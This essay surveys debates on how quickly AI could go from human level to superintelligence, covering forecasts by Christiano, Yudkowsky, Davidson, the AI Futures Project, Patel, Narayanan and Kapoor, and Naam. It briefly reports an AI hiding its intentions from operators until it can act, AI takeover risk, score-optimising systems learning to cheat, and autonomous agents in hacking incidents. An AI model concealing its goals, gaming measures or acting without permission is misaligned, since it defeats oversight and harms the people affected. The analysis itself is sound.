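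The same post describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year, but which people can measure only vaguely. When its IQ rises from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In a later year it rises from 66 to 200, and the AI transforms society. Christiano could fairly call this progress continuous because the growth rate never changed, but Yudkowsky could also fairly say that nobody had been warned.

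Yudkowsky also gave reasons why useful AI might not show up in world output. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the road for years after the cars worked. He said people could already design a vaccine in a day and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. An AI that could hide only most of its intentions from its operators might wait quietly until it could hide all of them. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until everyone suddenly died.

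These are good objections to using world output as a warning sign. They are weaker against Christiano's claim about AI research, because developers don't need a regulator's approval to use their own model to write code. An AI that is mediocre at AI research can have its full effect inside the company on the day it starts working.

The two men returned to Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. Christiano answered that evolution had not been optimizing for engineering ability. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a firm that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to open a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but a company that cared about profit would have opened one years earlier. Yudkowsky replied that humans had not been selected for nuclear engineering, yet the brain that evolved for chipping axes and outwitting neighbors turned out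 to be general enough for it.

Even if a small change in design can unlock that much generality, a sudden jump also requires AI companies to miss the change until late and then find it all at once. The blog's author thought the comparison deserved little weight, though he wasn't convinced that Christiano had won the wider argument. Christiano himself still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

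### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

The two also looked for a prediction they disagreed on and could check soon. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which the world's best school students attempt six very hard problems over two days. In November 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of winning a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 percent, and gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

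In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The contest's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medalists grade its model's answers.

Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability that Christiano had. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view about twice as much as Christiano's. That is a modest shift, and Yudkowsky hadn't committed to expecting a gold medal.

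Christiano could point out that progress toward the medal had been fairly gradual. DeepMind's 2024 system scored 28 points, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and it took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025 neither company's model solved the sixth problem, which was also the hardest for the human contestants. Yudkowsky could answer that a forecaster who relied on steady trends had underestimated how soon a striking ability would arrive.

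The forecast was a poor test of their main disagreement because it gave a date for the gold medal but didn't cover how gradual the progress towards it would be. Someone who expected smooth progress at twice Christiano's speed would have predicted the medal correctly, and so would someone who expected a sudden breakthrough in 2025. To distinguish these views, the forecast would have had to cover the scores in the years before the medal.

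### Christiano's forecast of November 2026

By late 2026 Christiano expected extremely rapid change. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but gave his forecasts as a private citizen. On 9 November he opened a three-lecture series in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He added that no quantitative model could supply a number and that any figure was someone's subjective opinion.

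He gave figures anyway a week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. He thinks there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI developers don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.

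His views had changed quickly. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4 percent. In the two months before the lectures, he raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50 percent to about two-thirds, though he said the data behind that estimate deserved little confidence.

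*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Christiano telling Patel that two developments had changed his mind. One was the performance of AI systems on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. The other was an assessment by METR and Anthropic, which he read as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over the previous six to 12 months.

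In his second lecture he claimed that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) also reports his caveat that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. This seriously weakens the comparison, since mathematicians don't have to train a model to check a proof.

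Christiano told Patel he was still happy with many of his past predictions, but that AI had moved "way faster" than he anticipated. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the dates, Christiano's view is remarkably close to the one he might have given in 2016.

Christiano's new forecast about AI research follows from his 2018 argument that AI that was mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that was very good at it. He now thinks he can see the mediocre stage in the data, and is extrapolating from it. If Yudkowsky had been right that precursors have little effect, there would have been nothing to extrapolate. But the data are disputed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure on its own models, found only a small increase in the rate of progress. It also describes the fear of a government's overthrow within six months as an outlier even among people worried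 about AI.

The new forecast is much harder to reconcile with what Christiano said about the economy. Suppose superintelligence arrives in November 2027 and world output immediately begins a one-year doubling. To pass his test, output must already have doubled since November 2023. If it grew by about 3 percent in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by 83 percent in the fourth. Growth anywhere near that seems unlikely, so this outcome would be a fast takeoff by his own definition. He had always allowed for that possibility, but in 2018 he expected weaker systems to transform the economy first.

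A takeoff could still count as slow under his test if the economy took several years to respond to superintelligence, for example because people and machines had to build factories, power stations and robots. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff partly by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries and spacecraft. She suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. If they are right about the delay, the four-year doubling might come after superintelligence, too late to serve as a warning.

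## The case that software research alone could compress years into months

Factories, power stations and robots take years to build, but an AI company can change its software on the chips it already has. Most current arguments for a short interval rely on this difference. They now involve a company running a very large number of AI researchers that do the same job as its human ones, rather than the single program rewriting its own source code that Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

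### From one program to a research workforce

Tom Davidson, now at the research nonprofit Forethought, thinks perhaps only a few dozen people produce the biggest advances in AI today. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* explains that if an AI could match them, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated the possible speedup in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined a leading company replacing its few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many automated ones. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year, and he thought this workforce could make ten years of such progress in less than one.

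His estimate allows for a lot of wasted effort. He assumes that a workforce 100,000 times as large makes progress only about ten times as fast, so each tenfold increase in researchers speeds up the work by about 60 percent. But if each tenfold increase added only 20 percent, the same workforce would be only about 2.5 times as fast as the human one.

The workforce could grow in stages. In February 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that no single recognizable event would probably mark the change.

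Suppose a company has enough chips to run 100,000 AI researchers and their experiments. The researchers discover how to run a model of the same ability with half the computation, so the company can now run 200,000 researchers on the same chips. If they also find a more efficient way to train models, the company can train a smarter successor without buying more chips. The larger or smarter workforce should then find the next improvement sooner, unless it is much harder to find.

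This loop requires no new chips, so growth in hardware would add to the speedup. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian article on an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, gives his cautious estimate that, including new chips, the number of AI agents the world can run may grow more than a thousandfold by 2030.

The loop can still slow down. Whether it accelerates depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even when AI does all the research. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow the loop.

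### Davidson's model of the years before full automation

Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy covers the period from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It includes chips and spending as well as software. Davidson first estimated how much AI would have to improve between those two points, then how quickly it would improve.

The distance is the extra effective compute needed to train the more capable AI. Davidson's best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The low end is based on human brains being three times the size of chimpanzee brains, because training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes roughly ten times the computation. The high end allows for AI's uneven abilities, since its memory and speed might let it automate a fifth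 of human work long before it could do the rest.

The speed is how fast effective compute grows. In a simple version of the model with no help from AI, effective compute grew about threefold a year on average, covering the distance in eight years. He then made the model more realistic in several steps.

| What the model includes | Years from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 |
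| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also helps with research and the wider economy | 5 |
| Many simulations with varied inputs, which favor a shorter distance | 4 |
| AI research may be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

AI's contribution cuts the time from 12 years to five. In the model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows, and people move to the tasks that remain. Davidson guessed that by the start of the period AI would have automated 20 to 40 percent of the tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast.

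The acceleration comes mostly at the end because the tasks AI can't yet do limit the speed-up. If AI does half the tasks instantly, research can go at most twice as fast, but the limit rises to tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent. Progress can therefore look unimpressive for several years and then become very fast in the last few months, provided that AI does learn the last few tasks.

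One in ten simulations finished within 0.8 years, and one in ten took longer than 12.5 years. In his own forecast, Davidson widened this range to 0.3 to 20 years, partly because the model leaves out delays in training and deploying AI. The model also leaves out data and training environments, and assumes that enough effective compute would produce AGI without a new paradigm.

His answer depends most on the distance, which depends on how hard AGI is to build. He assumed that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 calculations. If the figure were 10^31, his probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year would rise from about 25 percent to about 40 percent. If AGI is easier to build, the distance is shorter, and a company also has more room to speed up by using a larger share of the world's existing chips.

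The years after full automation weren't Davidson's main subject. He expected superintelligence within another year, mainly because AGI would increase the effort in software research more than tenfold, and software efficiency was already doubling about once a year. If ten times the effort meant ten times the pace, efficiency would double about every five weeks and grow roughly a thousandfold in a year. But more effort doesn't usually raise the pace in proportion, and he had no direct evidence of how much cleverer a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make an AI. He supported his estimate of under a year much less carefully than his estimate of three years.

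### How far and how fast software could improve

Daniel Eth and Davidson examined this later period in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, which could handle the whole research cycle, from choosing a question and designing an experiment to testing a new model. They ask whether ASARA could set off accelerating progress even with a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends mainly on *r*, which they think could well be above 1.

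The time it takes to train new models is an obstacle to progress this fast. Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements don't require a new model, and that more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs.

For example, suppose each generation of researchers makes training four times as efficient. The company could use a factor of two to improve the next model and the other factor of two to halve its training time. Its runs would take three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and all the runs together would take less than six months, however many generations followed, so training time would delay the explosion but not prevent it. But the example assumes that each generation finds its fourfold improvement faster than the last, which is the point in dispute.

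Software efficiency also has a physical limit, because every algorithm needs some computation. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how far away that limit is. People learn to do research from far less text than a language model reads, which is evidence that current training methods are very inefficient, and the brain itself is probably not the best possible design. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient after ASARA arrives. At the recent tenfold annual growth in effective compute, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

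Their model's two other inputs are *r* and the initial speed-up from ASARA, which they put at between twofold and 32-fold. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would.

The first of those results doesn't require much acceleration. If software efficiency normally improves threefold a year, an eightfold speed-up sustained for a year would multiply it by about 6,500. That is nearly four years of ordinary progress from software and chips combined, even if research gets no faster after the initial speed-up. Fitting ten years into one is much harder, because it needs either a very large initial speed-up or strong acceleration. It is impossible if the ceiling is only six years of progress away. Davidson and Houlden chose the ranges for the three inputs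 by judgment, not from data on past explosions, so the percentages reflect their opinions.

### *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its takeoff forecast starts with a superhuman coder, which can do all the programming that AI research requires. The forecast then moves to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI, then to a superintelligent AI researcher, and finally to ASI.

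For each step, the forecasters estimated how long people would need to make the same progress without AI, then divided that time by the factor by which AI speeds up research. A defender of the argument on the blog Interconnects suggests that people would need about five years for the first step without AI. The table uses the forecasters' central estimates, and its last column assumes that the speedup factor rises smoothly over each step.

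| Step | Time for people alone | Research speed-up during the step | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | About 5 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | About 2 months |

In total, 118 years of human research would fit into less than a year. If the speed-ups were all a fifth as large, the same steps would take a little over four years. The time humans alone would need is also very hard to estimate, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence.

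Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes Interconnects, thinks such speed-ups are very unlikely. He points out in *State of play of AI progress* that they have to reduce the time spent training models as well as writing code.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's group replaced the takeoff forecast with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the loop month by month instead of dividing one set of guesses by another. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, reached when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. As AI gets better at coding, the company can set up experiments faster, though it still needs chips to run them.

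The model then tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running. A researcher with better taste learns more from the same number of chips. As Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), many people see taste as the main reason AI companies still need human researchers.

Coding, research taste and chips together determine how fast the software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and research taste in the next round. The forecasters run the simulation until AI reaches each milestone, then repeat it with different inputs to get a range of dates. After the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the simulation continues to TED-AI, the level of the best professionals, and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

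The arrival date of the Automated Coder depends on how much effective compute it requires, which the forecasters have struggled to measure. They first used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him.

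By August the group preferred another method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). They estimate how much AI speeds up programmers, subtract 1 to get the part AI adds, and assume that part grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the speed-up at twofold and the doubling time at five months, and equated the Automated Coder with a twentyfold speed-up. The added part would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

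The same calculation would give 33 months if programmers were only 1.2 times as fast, and 13 months if they were four times as fast. Researchers disagree about the present speed-up by at least that much. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date to the other two, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

Lifland and colleagues also made the August version simulate training runs explicitly. Software improvements now help only after the company has trained a model that uses them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

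Then in November METR estimated that AI had greatly accelerated progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a less than 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by that month.

They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate. This made the SAR arrive much sooner, because most of those histories already contained an AI whose research taste was about as good as that of a typical human researcher at the company. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the SAR arrived somewhat later. Growth between May and November was slower than in most of the histories that matched November alone.

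The forecasters admit that they published in a hurry, may have made modeling errors, and couldn't work out why their earlier model had failed. Their forecast had already moved the other way in December 2025, when it changed to superintelligence in 2034, years later than in the original scenario, as The Independent reported in *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. The model is useful for showing how assumptions lead to dates, but the dates deserve little confidence because they change so much between updates. Mowshowitz agrees that superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, but worries that some people now treat it as the baseline.

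These three models also aren't independent evidence. Davidson wrote the first and co-wrote both Forethought papers. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave him feedback on the first, and their group's November forecast used another simple model of his, in which superintelligence takes about a year if software progress can accelerate by itself. All of them assume that research effort produces software efficiency in a fairly regular way and that enough efficiency produces intelligence, so if either assumption is badly wrong, all the models will be wrong.

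### Patel's comparison with mathematics

The models do little to explain why AI should become an excellent researcher soon. Patel (2026) offers a reason in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away, but he changed his mind after watching AI's progress in mathematics.

In 2023 language models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI improved so quickly at mathematics because a computer can check the answers, which lets a model practice on thousands of problems and learn from each success. Computers can also check answers in competitive programming, where AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

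He argues that AI research is checkable in the same way. A researcher who invents a training method can measure whether it produces a better model with the same amount of computation. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI can prove theorems but has shown very little ability to ask deep questions. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research, where companies want methods that work and don't much care about the theory behind them. An AI that tried thousands of combinations of known ideas might be very valuable to a company even if it were a mediocre mathematician.

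His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier because they already had the important ideas. This makes it plausible that a tireless system with wide knowledge could combine existing ideas sooner than people do. But it is easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them. In 2015 there were many other combinations to try, and somebody would have had to pay for the experiments.

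Patel also expects automated researchers to do far more work than human ones. Noahpinion, economist Noah Smith's blog, quotes Patel's estimate that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person. Since it doesn't stop at night or on weekends, each AI researcher would do roughly 50 times as much in a week. That comparison is reasonable for writing code or reading papers. But it wouldn't necessarily lead to 50 times as many discoveries, because a training experiment takes as long for an AI as for a person, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

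Cindy Wu objected on the social network X that much of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into good measures, and that a system which only improves its score may learn to cheat. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that researchers already have a good measure for the first stage of training, namely how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. He said they could also test how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

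These tests would be hard to pass without real ability, and Patel is right that advances in AI often spread beyond their original purpose. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. But his measures don't cover everything an AI company wants. It would be much harder to score a model's advice on a decision whose results take years to appear.

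Wu's other concern was data. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. But Patel says most of the improvement came from better methods of filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too. The finding is less informative about the later stages of training, for which companies also pay specialists to write exercises in law, medicine and other subjects.

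Patel accepts that today's AI is narrow. GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems, but he can't use it to edit his videos. He expects AI that is unusually good at AI research to remove such weaknesses by finding better ways for models to learn. He also expects it to fit the progress between OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6, released in 2026, into a single year. That is about six years of progress in one, which is more than the three years Davidson and Houlden considered more likely than not, but well short of the ten they thought unlikely.

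## The case for a long interval with no clear start

Patel expects automated researchers to fix the weak spots of today's AI quickly, but other writers expect some to last for years. They think AI will overtake people at one kind of work after another, and that nobody will be able to name the day it reached human level. Most of them still expect AI to change the world a great deal.

### Superhuman at proofs, unreliable at longer jobs

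On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Two organizations that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

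Some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. Only a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026), also a mathematician, thinks people will look back on the proof as the moment AI overtook humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

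Six days after the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that AI systems were still "remarkably bad" at writing. In *AI #197* he said OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and he kept using an older Claude model for most purposes.

Practical jobs show the same unevenness. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. But the technology writer Ramez Naam points out that even on the company's own research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models worked without human help only 86 percent of the time.

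Small error rates matter more as a job gets longer. A system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 20-step job correctly about 36 percent of the time. A long proof has far more steps, but Lean catches each mistake and the system can try again. Naam calls fields where answers can be checked this way "highly verifiable". He thinks AI is already superintelligent at some games and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics.

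Even in mathematics, it's hard to say exactly what AI has overtaken. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, so in this case having a proof didn't mean fully understanding it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hadn't decided by early December whether to pay. Its rules date from before AI could do such work, as The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* explains.

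Because AI's abilities are so uneven, the start of the interval depends on which ability counts. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, so the interval is almost 30 years old if it began when AI first surpassed the best people at an intellectual task. It hasn't begun if AI's weakest skill must first reach human level. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a long period in which AI surpasses people at some tasks but remains worse at others that the same work requires.

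An interval with no clear start can still be short. Dusk has no exact beginning, but it's dark an hour later. Uneven abilities produce a long interval only if the weak skills also improve slowly.

People who expect a short interval reply that AI only has to reach human level at AI research, because automated researchers could then improve its other skills.

Patel himself used to find this hard to believe. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out how to build AGI while lacking the learning abilities of a child. He pointed out that AI companies were paying to train models on web browsers and Excel, although people don't need to rehearse every program they might use. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job. By his reasoning at the time, a model that could do so would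 have been a sign that AGI was close.

AI's progress in mathematics changed Naam's mind in 2026, although he wrote in September that even the most powerful models still struggled to learn reliably from experience.

### Adoption as the slow step

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) make a different argument for a long interval. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Thompson (2026) also stresses this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe present AI, predict the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat AI.

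Narayanan and Kapoor care less about an AI's intelligence than about its power to change the world, which people give it by putting it to use. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale of intelligence, so they wouldn't accept Urban's staircase as a way to measure the interval.

They divide technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan illustrates this in slides for the World Bank. Language models are the invention, and a code editor that uses one is an innovation. Diffusion starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt to the technology, perhaps by expecting software tailored to each of them. Rapid progress in language models doesn't guarantee rapid innovation or diffusion.

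Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory productivity rose little for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work to benefit from electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what AI can do. They also distrust benchmarks as a guide to usefulness. A tool for predicting sepsis, for instance, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

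Even software that anyone can open in a browser spreads more slowly than its abilities improve. Narayanan cites OpenAI's figures for its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, fewer than 1 percent of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users were using these models each day in 2025. But part of that delay was easy to remove, because users had been choosing the models from a menu and GPT-5 began selecting them automatically.

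These delays matter much less inside an AI company that uses its own models for research, so it could reach superintelligence before the rest of the economy changed much.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes how this might look from outside. In the fast scenario she sketches, AI improves itself for months while batteries, materials and spacecraft develop at nearly their old pace. The resulting superintelligence then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries.

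Slow adoption so far is therefore poor evidence against a fast takeoff, because both sides predict it. Evidence from inside the companies is more useful, but outsiders get it late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress has kept its old pace, apart from one jump. He thinks that argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

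Narayanan has said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, wouldn't be an exception to the usual pattern of slow diffusion. That is plausible for anything that requires a factory, a license or a customer's trust, but less so for AI that acts without permission. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that several hacking incidents in 2026 involved autonomous AI agents. The victims hadn't chosen to deploy those agents. Breaking into an organization is much easier than running one, but an AI can evidently affect an organization without its consent.

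It's hard to say what would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their follow-up to the essay, they find it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 persuaded people of their view, because one product is so little evidence. By the same standard, one spectacular model shouldn't count against them. They also call their position a worldview and accept that opposing worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, likewise conclude that such disputes depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts about AI.

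But the thesis does make a testable prediction that adoption will lag decades behind capability. That prediction would be wrong if hospitals, courts and banks handed important decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them. A laboratory breakthrough wouldn't test it. The thesis is therefore more useful for forecasting when AI will transform society than how long AI will take to become superintelligent.

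### Growth that needs the whole economy

Erdil and Barnett, who wrote the Epoch AI essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, think AI could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than today, or more. They expect most of that acceleration to come from AI doing ordinary work, with automated research playing a smaller part. One of them added in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay that he expects AI to match or exceed people in virtually every field in the long run.

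Erdil and Barnett argue that people overestimate how much research contributes to growth. Between 1988 and 2022, American labor productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research added about another 0.2. Equipment, buildings and other capital accounted for about half of the growth. Much of the rest came from things like better management and practice on the job.

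A 1 percent increase in labor raises American output by about 0.6 percent, which Epoch AI thinks is probably about five times the effect of a 1 percent increase in research. On those figures, doubling labor would raise output by about 52 percent, and doubling research would raise it by about 9 percent.

Growth could accelerate because extra output would pay for extra workers. Today a richer country can buy more machines but not more people. If AI did the work, its owners could spend their profits on both machines and AI workers, and doubling both would roughly double output. Practice and better infrastructure would raise productivity further, so each round of growth could be faster than the last. Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion".

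Epoch's GATE model puts a similar loop into equations. Investment in chips and software allows AI to perform a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, some of which pays for more investment. Cotra points out that GATE, like Christiano's test, measures takeoff by economic output. By that measure, a superintelligence that hadn't yet changed production wouldn't count as a takeoff.

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can fully replace researchers. They reviewed 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. By the time AI can do the whole job, they argue, it will be able to do most other jobs too. People would therefore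 live through several disruptive waves of automation before AI transformed science or medicine.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. The figures on economic value also don't establish which work will be automated first. Automating offices might be worth far more to society, but an AI company can still use its best models for AI research first, because that is the work it most wants done.

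A company can also pay for this before the economy grows. Anthropic went public in November 2026 in what Hindustan Times describes as a trillion-dollar share offering, so investors are willing to pay in advance for profits they expect later. But a new chip factory takes time to build even when the money is available, and this part of Erdil and Barnett's case is stronger.

They think better software requires experiments as well as clever researchers, so an automated laboratory would eventually run short of computing power. They admit that the evidence is poor and that AI research might be unusual. They also accept that a software-only explosion would be possible in principle if extra thinking could readily replace experiments. Evidence of such substitution would undermine their main reason for expecting the rest of the economy to matter so much.

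METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic counts somewhat against another of Erdil and Barnett's predictions, that AI progress would come mainly from building more computing infrastructure. METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI and found that the growth of training compute hadn't sped up. Some skeptics reply that Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. If that spending explains the gains, the prediction could still be right.

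### Naam's forecast of rapid progress without a runaway

Naam, who was early to predict the rise of solar power and batteries, wrote a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026. He expects AI to improve extremely quickly by the standards of nearly any other technology, but he doubts that it will suddenly become superintelligent. Smith doubts that the dispute matters much in practice.

Naam distinguishes five types of self-improvement. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. In Types 2 to 4, AI works with increasing autonomy, but further improvements still become harder to get. Type 5 is the runaway loop, which requires accelerating returns.

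He saw real progress on Types 1 and 2, including powerful models that train smaller ones. He saw no clear evidence of Type 3, despite strong claims from the Chinese company Alibaba, and certainly none of Type 4. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but thinks even that wouldn't be enough for Type 5. He calculates that the current feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

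Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume a workforce of millions of AI researchers. In October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepted that more agents can solve many problems faster, but argued that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems.

If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 0.1, doubling output takes 1,024 times as many agents, and doubling it again takes more than a million times as many as at the start. Naam thinks the clearest experiments with larger teams point to returns that diminish even more sharply, though he wishes there were more data. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem by 10,000 agents doesn't by itself show how much the extra agents contributed, so it doesn't refute him.

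METR's report is a more serious challenge. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR then estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam may have been right about the released models but wrong about progress inside the company. People who expect a short interval worry most that outsiders will miss such internal progress.

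Other findings in the report fit his view better. Anthropic's researchers were still in control and used AI mostly as an assistant. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no significant bottlenecks ahead, but Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't check whether it answers Naam's argument about diminishing returns.

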